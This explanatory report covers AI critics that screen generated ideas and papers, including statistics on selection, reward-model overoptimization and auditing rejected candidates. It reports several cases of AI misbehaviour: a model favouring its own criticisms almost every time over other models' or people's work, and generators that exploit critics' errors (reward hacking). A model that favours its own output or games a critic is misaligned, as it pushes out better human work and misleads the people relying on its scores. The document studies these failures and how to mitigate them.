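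Authors don't want to read 512 criticisms of a paper, so the researchers separately tested whether models could shorten a long list. They started with 256 criticisms per paper, which covered 79% of the concerns, weighted by seriousness, and asked models to choose 32. The best possible 32 would still have covered 79%. The two models that saw only the paper and the criticisms chose sets that covered 40% and 44%, so even the better one lost 35 percentage points.

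The system grouped similar criticisms and then chose one from each group, and most of the loss came from the choice. Grouping lowered coverage by only about 4 points, since a perfect choice from each group would still have covered 75.5%. But in about half of the groups that contained a reviewer's concern, only one criticism expressed it, and the models often chose another. One model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.16 with how useful the criticisms proved.

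It isn't clear how far the models beat random selection. The 256 criticisms included 660 matches with reviewers' concerns, or about five for each concern covered. If the matches were evenly spread, a random selection of 32 criticisms would cover 36% of the concerns, counting serious and minor concerns equally. Counted the same way, the models covered 35% and 39%. The matches were uneven, so random selection would have covered less than 36%, perhaps much less.

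The reviewers' concerns are also incomplete as a reference. One generated criticism pointed out that a paper had extracted answers from reasoning models differently than from other models, which could distort the comparison. It counted as a miss because no reviewer had raised it. The number of matches depended heavily on the model doing the matching. At the same threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol found the 660 matches, while DeepSeek V4 Flash found eight.

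### Preference for a model's own output

In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol chose from pools that mixed its own criticisms with other models', without labels showing which model wrote each one. It chose its own 319 times out of 320. Sol's criticisms could have been better, but the study can't show this, because Sol also decided which criticisms matched the reviewers' concerns. A bias toward its own style could have affected both the choices and the test.

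Hong found a similar bias in Epoch AI's trials on real work, where models preferred their own output to better work by people. A critic with this bias would be especially harmful when screening a mix of human and AI proposals, since it could remove the better human ones before anyone saw them.

The bias also undoes the benefit of using several generators. On 93 papers, Parsa and Rezaei took 32 criticisms from Sol and 32 from DeepSeek. Sol's criticisms covered 39% of reviewers' concerns and DeepSeek's covered 42%, but together they covered 54%. A selector that discards everything from one model loses the concerns that only that model found. Reserving places on the shortlist for each generator would limit this loss, even if the bias remained.

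### Cases where experts valued the results

Screening has helped experts find ideas worth testing. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that generates biomedical hypotheses. One part compares hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates and updates their Elo ratings, the scores that chess players use. Other parts revise the strongest hypotheses and return them to the tournament. Scientists then choose which ones to test in the laboratory.

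Some of the system's choices did well in laboratory tests. Drugs proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited tumour cells at doses doctors could plausibly use, and proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis showed promise in lab-grown liver tissue. On exam questions with known answers, the system's answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct.

These results show that the whole process can produce hypotheses worth an expert's time, but not how much the tournament contributed. The generator might have produced equally good hypotheses without it, and the scientists did the final selection. To measure the tournament's contribution, the researchers would have had to include some low-ranked hypotheses in the laboratory tests without telling the scientists which they were. Performance on the exam questions doesn't establish that contribution either, because a ranker that recognises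 correct answers may still be poor at spotting promising ideas.

Chess puzzles are an easier case because a computer can measure part of what people enjoy. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Xidong Feng, Vivek Veeriah and colleagues trained a generator with rewards based on how chess engines search a position. A good puzzle should have one winning solution, and that solution should look wrong at first. Training raised the share of puzzles that passed the researchers' test for counter-intuitive solutions from 0.22% to 2.5%. Human experts rated the selected puzzles as more creative and enjoyable than puzzles from books, and three well-known chess experts endorsed a booklet of them.

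Even so, the same engine-based measure shaped the generator and helped select its output, so we can't separate the two effects from the ratings. Experts would also have had to rate some rejected puzzles to show whether the filter had discarded beautiful ones with natural-looking solutions.

Graphic design has no equivalent of a chess engine to score candidates objectively. Full Bleed's *A designer-annotated benchmark for judging AI graphic design* describes a different dataset, also called TASTE. Two groups of five professional designers judged AI-generated images on nine criteria, such as typography and layout. The automated judges that most teams use did not agree with the designers.

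### Is disagreement noise or information?

People who build critics disagree about what to do when experts give different verdicts. One approach is to treat the differences as error around a true value, and either average more opinions or keep only the cases where people agree. In *Truth Is a Lie*, a paper on labelling text, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against this because disagreement can show that an example is ambiguous. Plank (2022) similarly argued for keeping the different labels in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*.

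TASTE gives some support to each side. Before discussion, its researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 classify the causes of 129 disagreements:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the evidence, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
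| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for about a third of the disagreements. These are errors, so there is no reason to train a critic to reproduce them. Differences in people's expectations and in how they weigh criteria account for 44%, and these can remain even when both people fully understand the proposal.

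Averaging two partners' scores did not remove their errors. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement with other researchers was 59% before the partners talked, 68% afterwards, and 57% when their original scores were averaged instead. If one person has misread a proposal, averaging keeps half of the mistake, while a conversation can correct it. The evidence is thin, however, because the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, and agreement did not rise after discussion when judgements at all levels of confidence were included.

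TASTE keeps only confident, clear-cut judgements, which makes it a more reliable test but leaves out most of what a screen has to handle. Only about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion met the standard for confidence. The labels also come largely from a few people, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92. A critic that did well on TASTE could still be useless on the proposals that divide a panel, which may include the most original ones.

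Some benchmarks replace the expert panel with another reference. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with what researchers in the same fields published the following year. The AI agents matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Such references allow scoring without expert agreement, but they favour work that is popular or that people were already going to do.

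*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower reference. It contains 1,099 proposals rebuilt from ICLR submissions and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness alone. Judging each quality separately makes it easier to see what people disagree about and lets a team treat each one differently, for example by rejecting ideas with unsound methods while keeping those that only some reviewers find exciting.

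The right way to handle a disagreement between experts also depends on its cause. A second reading can correct a misunderstanding, and an experiment can show whether a technique generalises. But neither can determine how much weight to give novelty relative to tractability. Whoever builds the critic has to choose those weights, and averaging the experts' scores is one way to do so.

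## What happens when selection on the critic's score is strong

Even a carefully trained critic makes some errors. Passing only the highest-scoring candidates concentrates those errors, because a candidate the critic overrates is more likely to reach the top than one it underrates. Often the only effect is that the scores overstate how good the selected candidates are, but with some critics, stricter selection eventually makes the selected candidates worse.

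### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. In its simplest example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average 0, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 options, the disappointment grows to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

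The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more, because the highest estimate then belongs to the best option more often. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007), when the true values are spaced 1 apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At a spacing of 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

The same thing happens in a screen. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 in the pool, and the critic's score is the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 3. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.5, as in many of the earlier examples. In a pool of 1,000, the top score averages about 6.5, but the candidate that earned it has an expected quality of only 1.6. If quality and error both average 0, the general rule is

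expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

so here a team should divide every score by 4. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind, which pulls each estimate towards what was plausible before anyone made it.

When all the scores are equally noisy, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the screen passes the same candidates. The correction can change the winner if some scores are noisier than others, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. For example, a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 corresponds to an expected quality of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 corresponds to 1.5. For teams that have to report how good their winners are, Mudd (2026) describes a correction in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that removed more bias than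 existing methods in tests at Meta.

With this kind of error, a candidate's expected quality is a quarter of its score. Candidates with higher scores are therefore still better on average, so the error never makes strict selection harmful.

### When the highest scores belong to bad candidates

A critic can also be badly wrong about a few unusual candidates. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping. Few candidates are that long, but strict selection picks them out because their scores are so high.

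Suppose the critic's score again has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, but 1 candidate in 1,000 has a trait that gives it a higher score than any normal candidate. These flawed candidates are only of average quality. The gain is again in standard deviations.

| Pass rate | Flawed share of passed candidates | Gain | Gain if there were no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1.22 | 1.33 |
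| 1 in 500 | 50% | 0.84 | 1.59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 1.68 |

The gain peaks at a pass rate of about 1 in 120. At 1 in 1,000, the team would do just as well picking at random. Testing the critic on a few hundred random candidates probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because most such samples would contain no flawed candidates.

### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers compare selection methods by measuring how far each one moves the output from what the generator would normally produce. The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each candidate, then averaging over the selected candidates. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

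For a screen that passes the top fraction *f* of a pool, the calculation takes one step. Every candidate that passes becomes 1/*f* times as likely as before, so

divergence = log(1/*f*)

In *best-of-n* selection, the generator produces *n* candidates and the critic keeps the one with the highest score. The winner falls at percentile *u* of the generator's output with probability density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

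divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This is the most that best-of-*n* can move the output. Ties between candidates make the true figure smaller.

| Selection | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| West and colleagues' strictest filter (2.5 of 6.5 million statements) | 0.96 |
| Best of 10 | 1.40 |
| The running example (114 of 1,000) | 2.17 |
| Top 1% | 4.61 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.91 |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 |

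Each extra nat requires almost three times as many candidates, so most screens select only mildly.

### The rise and fall of quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as selection on a critic's score gets stronger. Buying enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then selected answers with a small critic and checked them with the gold model.

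For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence, *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each critic, and the generator's average output scores 0. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back at 0 when *d* is twice as large, which means four times the divergence. If a critic's curve peaked at the best of 50, for instance, selection would have to reach roughly the best of 340,000 before the winners were no better than random answers. The researchers chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

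The two terms roughly correspond to the two kinds of error. With normally distributed errors, the gain from selection grows approximately in proportion to *d*, and noisier scores make *a* smaller. Such errors alone can't make the curve turn down, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the second term to candidates unlike anything in the critic's training data. Larger critics had a smaller *b*, and critics trained on more data also did better.

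The answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show what the critic was selecting. The critic's highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge". Its highest-scoring answer out of 100 was a rambling one about a tornado, which scored above the sponge with the critic (0.90 against 0.23) but below it with the gold model (−0.34 against 0.48). Its highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored that higher than the sponge. The smooth curve appears only when the researchers average over many questions, and the gold model's own scoring is evidently imperfect.

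The decline also appears on problems with known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026, *From Curiosity to Caution*) had a critic choose among a small language model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when the critic chose from 512 answers, a divergence of only about 5 nats. On harder reasoning problems from many fields, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

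### Why the shape of the errors matters

Whether strict selection helps or hurts depends partly on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treated the score as true quality plus an independent error and asked what happens as the threshold rises without limit. They proved two results:

- If very large errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a normal distribution, the average quality of what passes keeps rising for as long as better candidates exist.
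- If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, and quality is not, the average quality of what passes falls back to the pool average.

When the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is much more likely to come from one enormous error than from a large error combined with high quality, so the candidates that pass are of ordinary quality. Developers who train a generator on a critic often penalise it for diverging from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed, because the generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence and no improvement in quality.

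Real critics may not have such errors. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 chatbot outputs with a reward model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing dramatic. However, they did not measure the errors directly, and a stronger search might have found more extreme scores.

If large errors are rare, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the size of the error may depend on the candidate's quality. In one of their examples, quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the critic scores every candidate above 1 or below -1 exactly right. For the mediocre candidates in between, its errors average 0 but have a standard deviation of 2. Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 then lowers the average quality of the candidates that pass from about 0.57 to 0.32, because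 mediocre candidates that the critic overrates outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to 1 above the higher threshold.

### How many labels strong selection needs

A critic trained on more comparisons can withstand stronger selection, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and *K* the divergence that the team allows. Then

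gain ≤ *σ* √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

*K* appears in this formula because a selection rule can't gain much if it barely changes the output. The other limit comes from the labels, since *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, and even a perfect judge of those could do no better than pick the best relevant one. Aouad and colleagues also constructed cases that come within a constant factor of the limit. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, so raising the larger one achieves little.

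For a screen that passes the top fraction *f*, the two limits are about equal when 1/*f* is near 2*pM*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and *p* = 1%, that means passing about 1 in 200. This is at best a rough guide, because nobody knows *p* for a real critic, and a real critic also generalises to responses it has never seen.

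The researchers then tested how the gain depends on *M*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to produce the reference verdicts, and trained critics with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each critic chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded its gain at the value of *n* that worked best. The table compares formulas for the smallest critic. An *R*² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

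| Gain grows with | *R*² |
|---|---|
| √log *M* | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

The data for this critic don't show which of the first two formulas fits better, though the predicted formula fits significantly better for the larger critics. It also fits well (*R*² of 0.95) when the smallest critic is trained on noisy labels, about a third of which differ from the reference verdicts.

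Under either formula, buying a great many labels brings little improvement. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only 40%, and doubling its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The first few thousand labels help much more. Gao and colleagues' critics were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training them four times on the same data didn't help, but four times as much data did. Once a critic works reasonably well, reviewing more of its top candidates is probably a better use of people's time than labelling more random pairs.

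The experiment may underestimate the value of labels that a team chooses more carefully. All its comparisons were between random answers, and verdicts on high-scoring candidates might teach a critic more about the errors that matter under strong selection. The results are too optimistic in another way, because the researchers used the reference judge to find the best *n* for each critic, while a team would have to use human reviews.

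### Generators that adapt to the critic

In the cases so far, the pool of candidates is fixed before the critic scores it. Bad candidates that the critic scores highly therefore appear only as often as the generator produces them. The risk is greater when the generator can adapt to the critic's scores.

The simplest response to a rejection is to try again. Suppose the 1,000 candidates in the running example are answers to 1,000 different problems, and the generator can solve only 20 of them. With one attempt per problem, 16 good answers and 98 bad ones pass. Suppose instead that the generator gets up to 10 attempts at each problem, stopping when the critic approves one. If the critic's errors on different attempts are independent, almost all of the 20 good answers pass, but so do 638 bad ones. Precision falls from 14% to 3%, although the critic is as accurate on each attempt as before.

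Real errors are partly shared between attempts, so the damage would usually be smaller. Still, Aletheia worked this way, and most of the answers its verifier approved were fundamentally flawed. Feedback can help a generator fix real mistakes, as the designers intended, but it can also steer the generator towards mistakes the critic doesn't detect.

Training the generator on the critic's scores can produce more divergence than best-of-*n*. Best-of-*n* would need about 10<sup>22</sup> candidates to reach a divergence of 50 nats, while in Gao and colleagues' experiments, divergence under training grew with roughly the square of the number of steps. More divergence is not necessarily worse, since at equal critic scores, training reached a higher peak on the gold model than best-of-*n* did.

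Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models on critics of various sizes. Their reference judge was a larger model trained on Reddit votes. Some critics gave a verdict directly, while others reasoned first and were more accurate on held-out pairs of human stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the generator trained on the less accurate, direct critic reached a higher peak Elo rating. In one run with a reasoning critic, the generator's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Larger generators trained on the reasoning critics also peaked sooner, the largest after about 130 steps and the two smallest near the end of the 460-step run.

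Those rankings depend on the reference judge, which also gave its verdicts directly and so may have favoured critics like itself. When a different model compared the best outputs from the two kinds of critic, it preferred those from direct-verdict critics in only 42 of 80 cases. The loss of variety is easier to establish, since 94% of the stories at the peak of one of the most successful runs began with the same line.

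Skipping the critic and training the generator directly on people's preferences does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods for writing summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality showed the same rise and fall with all three. When the generator was allowed to diverge further from its starting model, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data. Correcting for the increasing length of the summaries did not stop the decline.

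### What a final human review can repair

People who review the shortlist can reject the flawed candidates, unless whatever led the critic to score them too highly also misleads the reviewers, but they can't recover the good candidates that the flawed ones pushed off the list.

The critic described earlier gives its highest scores to 1 in 1,000 candidates, all of them flawed, so a pool of 10,000 contains about 10 of these. If people review the top 100, they waste 10 reviews but still have 90 strong candidates to choose from. If they review only the top 10, every candidate they see is flawed. With a pool of 1,000, a shortlist of 10 would contain only about one flawed candidate. Enlarging the pool without lengthening the shortlist can therefore make the critic useless as a screen.

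Reviewers would at least notice a shortlist full of junk, and could then look further down the ranking. This helps much less if the generator has adapted to the critic. If training raises the flawed share of the pool from 0.1% to 20%, and the critic ranks those candidates highest, a screen that passes the top 10% passes only flawed candidates. Reviewers would have to read past the top fifth of the pool to reach the first sound one. They also can't restore variety to a pool of near-copies without a different generator or an earlier version of the same one.

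### Remedies at the point of selection

The simplest remedy is to let more candidates pass. In the example with the 1-in-1,000 flaw, moving from a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the gain from 0 to 1.22 but requires ten times as many reviews. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which increasingly strong selection on an imperfect score must eventually make results worse. It also introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the best selection strength, which clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-*n* in tests. A team could similarly have people review winners chosen at several strengths and stop increasing the strength when their verdicts stop improving.

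Another remedy is an *ensemble*, in which several critics score each candidate and the team averages their scores. This works well only if the critics make different mistakes. If five critics each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, their average score has a correlation of 0.79 with quality when their errors are independent, but only 0.53 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another. Critics built from similar models are probably closer to the second case, given how often Rao and Callison-Burch found different judges making the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, who conclude in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

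A *pessimistic* score subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so a high score counts for less when it is uncertain. Yu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by training a small network to predict the critic's internal state on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and the size of its error becomes the penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best *n* and then at *n* = 512.

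| Problems | Critic alone | Critic with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline in every case. But on the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the critic and choose the most typical answer, so using the critic's scores made the results worse. The network was trained only on answers to grade-school problems, which makes the result on the other sets more impressive.

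Typical answers in a familiar format are likely to be good on exam questions, where the generator's usual mistake is to ramble or leave out the final answer. They are less likely to suit a team looking for original research. In TASTE, the researchers tended to prefer the more novel proposals, which a penalty on unusual candidates would mark down. A looser cutoff is safer for such a pool because it leaves the decision about unusual candidates to people.

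## Good candidates the critic rejects, and how to estimate them

A looser cutoff lets reviewers see more of the unusual candidates, but they still don't know how many good ones fall below it. To count those, they would have to judge the rejected candidates, which is the work the critic is meant to spare them.

### Verdicts that nobody gives

Machine-learning researchers call these missing verdicts the *selective labels* problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. The released defendants aren't a random sample, because judges picked them for seeming safe. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system therefore come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

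The 2017 paper proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The model then picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to return with how many of the stricter judge's do, so they don't have to guess what the jailed defendants would have done.

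If people have reviewed the top 200 candidates in a pool, a team can use their verdicts to tell which of two critics would choose the better 100 from those 200, but not whether either critic would have found good candidates ranked below them.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. A hard cut leaves some kinds of candidate with no verdicts, so there are none to weight.

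### How retraining preserves an error

Suppose a screen passes every candidate that the critic gives at least a 3% chance of being good. The critic gives algebraic proofs a 5% chance when 1% are good, and geometric proofs a 1% chance when 5% are good. Reviewers see the algebraic proofs and reject almost all of them, and retraining lowers the critic's prediction for that group. Reviewers never see the geometric proofs, so retraining has no verdicts with which to correct the 1% estimate. Over several rounds, precision improves while the screen keeps rejecting good geometric proofs.

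*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied this effect with data on applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. Its models predicted from a résumé whether the firm would hire an applicant after interviews, so they worked much like proxy critics. One model always chose the applicants with the highest predictions, then retrained on the results. The other, an *upper confidence bound* model, ranked applicants by an optimistic estimate. If two applicants had the same prediction, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher, because interviewing that applicant would provide more information.

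| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model choosing the highest predictions | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model favouring uncertain applicants | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose applicants who were much more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices. Exploration reduced the hire rate by five percentage points, but it led to far more interviews for groups with few examples in the training data.

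The hire rates are estimates, because the firm had not interviewed everyone the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred the missing outcomes from similar applicants who did get interviews. They also compared strict and lenient screeners, to whom the firm had assigned applicants at random, and found that the strict screeners' choices did no better in interviews. That suggests the screeners weren't spotting strengths that the models had missed.

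Exploration can happen all at once or continuously. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) describes an earlier method that accepts everyone for the first few rounds and then learns from the results. The paper's own method explores in every round but limits the number of bad acceptances. With a critic, the earlier method would require people to review the early pools in full. Continuous exploration would instead reserve some places on each shortlist for candidates the critic rejects, which is safer if the generator keeps changing.

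### Why unusual candidates are at most risk

A critic can reject good but unusual candidates even when its predictions are as accurate as its information allows. Suppose a few candidates in the running example are of an unfamiliar kind. Their quality has the same average and spread as that of the other candidates, but the critic's predictions for them correlate with the reference judgement at only 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the rest.

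When a critic trained on ratings has little information about a candidate, squared loss keeps its prediction near the average rating. Its predictions for the unfamiliar candidates therefore vary only a third as much as those for the familiar ones. Under the normal model, a cutoff that passes 11.4% of the familiar candidates would pass only about 1 in 6,700 of the unfamiliar ones, even though both groups contain the same share of good candidates.

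Much of this loss comes from ranking candidates by their expected rating, which doesn't reflect the chance that an unfamiliar candidate with a middling prediction might be excellent. If the critic instead predicted each candidate's chance of being in the top 2%, the equivalent cutoff would pass about 7% of the unfamiliar candidates. A team looking for rare successes should therefore train its critic on whether reviewers considered a candidate outstanding, rather than on average ratings.

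Language models also tend to give research ideas middling scores. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), several models given a scoring rubric, an idea and a list of related work tended to avoid extreme ratings, including the highest, "highly novel and innovative". *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three model judges with human raters and found that the models rarely gave the extreme scores that people gave routinely.

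According to *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), the models' reasoning about novelty often resembles people's, but their final scores cluster in the middle. Clustered scores can still put candidates in the right order, but they make ties more common. The paper's method estimates novelty from the model's internal states while it reasons, then gives the model that estimate before it answers. This improved performance by 22.3% over strong alternatives, but it only works for models whose internal states are accessible.

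Rewarding ideas that a model rates as novel can also be a mistake. *HindSight* (2026) compared generated ideas with research published later. The model judges favoured ambitious, broadly stated ideas, and the ideas they rated most novel tended to match later research less well. They could rate a technically grounded idea as incremental even when it anticipated where a field was going. As *HindSight* acknowledges, the test favours ideas that other researchers were about to have anyway, so it may undervalue truly original ones. Still, the results suggest that a critic can reject good candidates for looking too ordinary as well as too strange.

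### Variety in the shortlist as a whole

A critic that scores candidates one at a time can't detect that they are all alike. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a thousand ideas could each seem novel compared with the published literature and still follow a handful of templates. It recommends measuring the accepted set as a whole, for example by how much of the field the set covers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) makes the same distinction for product ideas. It measures diversity by how much the ideas in a set differ in meaning, and warns that language models may produce ideas that rate well individually but make the set more uniform.

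Disagreement among reviewers makes the problem worse. Suppose 60% of reviewers like only style A and 40% like only style B. A critic trained on all their verdicts scores every A at 0.6 and every B at 0.4. If there are enough A candidates to fill the shortlist, no B will pass, even though 40% of reviewers would have preferred one.

Training a generator on pooled preferences has a similar effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard method can effectively raise the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. At the 10th power, a 60–40 split becomes roughly 98–2.

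One remedy is to select candidates using more than one set of preferences. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyses generators that developers retrain on selected outputs. If the selection alternates between two sets of preferences, the generator keeps producing outputs that suit each. When the two sets have little in common, each one's share of the output approaches the share of the time it was used. This is a theoretical result about retraining, but a screen can apply the idea more directly by giving each group of reviewers its own critic and a share of the shortlist.

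Screening doesn't always reduce variety. West and colleagues' filter increased the share of distinct statements because the bad ones were repetitive. A team can check how its own critic affects variety by comparing the shortlist with a random draw of the same size from the pool.

### Auditing the rejects

People already review every candidate that passes, so an audit only requires them to review some of the rejects as well. In the running example, 4 of the 886 rejects are good. People could estimate that number by reviewing 100 randomly chosen rejects and multiplying the number of good ones they find by 8.86.

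| Good candidates in the audit | Chance | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.9% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31.6% | 9 | 64% |
| 2 or more | 6.5% | 18 or more | 47% or less |

No possible audit result gives the true recall of 80%, and the most likely result, finding no good candidates, gives an estimate of 100%. A team that finds none should calculate how many could remain among the rejects. If a share *p* of the rejects is good, the chance of finding none in *n* reviews is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding none in 100 reviews is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3%, or some 27 missed candidates, in which case recall could be as low as 37%.

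Combining audits from several rounds makes the estimate more precise. If a team audits 100 rejects from each of ten similar pools and finds 5 good candidates in total, its best estimate is that the critic missed 44 good candidates across the ten pools and had a recall of 78%, with a 95% range of roughly 61% to 92%. The 1,000 audit reviews equal 11% of the 8,860 reviews that the screen saved.

A team can also sample more heavily where good rejects are likely. In the normal model, about 3 of the 4 missed candidates would be among the 200 just below the cutoff. If people review 50 of those 200 and 50 of the other 686, the chance of finding at least one good candidate rises from 38% to 61%.

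The team then has to reweight the results, because the upper group is over-represented. Each good candidate found in the upper group represents 200/50 = 4 good candidates, and each one found in the lower group represents 686/50, or about 14. With reweighting, these 100 reviews give an estimate as precise as about 138 random reviews would.

Auditing only the rejected candidates near the cutoff would be a mistake. The normal model assumes that good candidates become steadily rarer as the score falls, but the critic may give very low scores to an entire kind of good candidate, and only a sample from the bottom can reveal that.

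Reviewers' mistakes matter more in an audit than in an ordinary review. If reviewers wrongly approve 1% of bad candidates, an audit of 100 rejected candidates will count about one bad candidate as good. Multiplying the result by nine to cover all the rejected candidates then adds about nine to the estimated number of good candidates lost. A second person should therefore check every candidate the reviewers approve, which takes little time because there are so few.

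### What legal document review has learned

Lawyers have faced this problem for years, because a court case can require a company to find and hand over every document on a subject from among hundreds of thousands of emails. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared computer-assisted searches with manual review, using 836,165 documents from the energy company Enron.

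A team from the company H5 and a team from the University of Waterloo handled five requests between them. The Waterloo team searched for relevant documents, trained a model on its own verdicts, and read the remaining documents in order of predicted relevance. Law students and professional reviewers did the manual review. A senior lawyer for each request settled disputed verdicts.

| | Recall | Precision | Documents people read |
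|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% | 1.9% |
| Manual review | 59.3% | 31.7% | 100% |

The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. Grossman and Cormack also chose the two teams, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry, so the results show that such systems can perform this well, not that they typically do.

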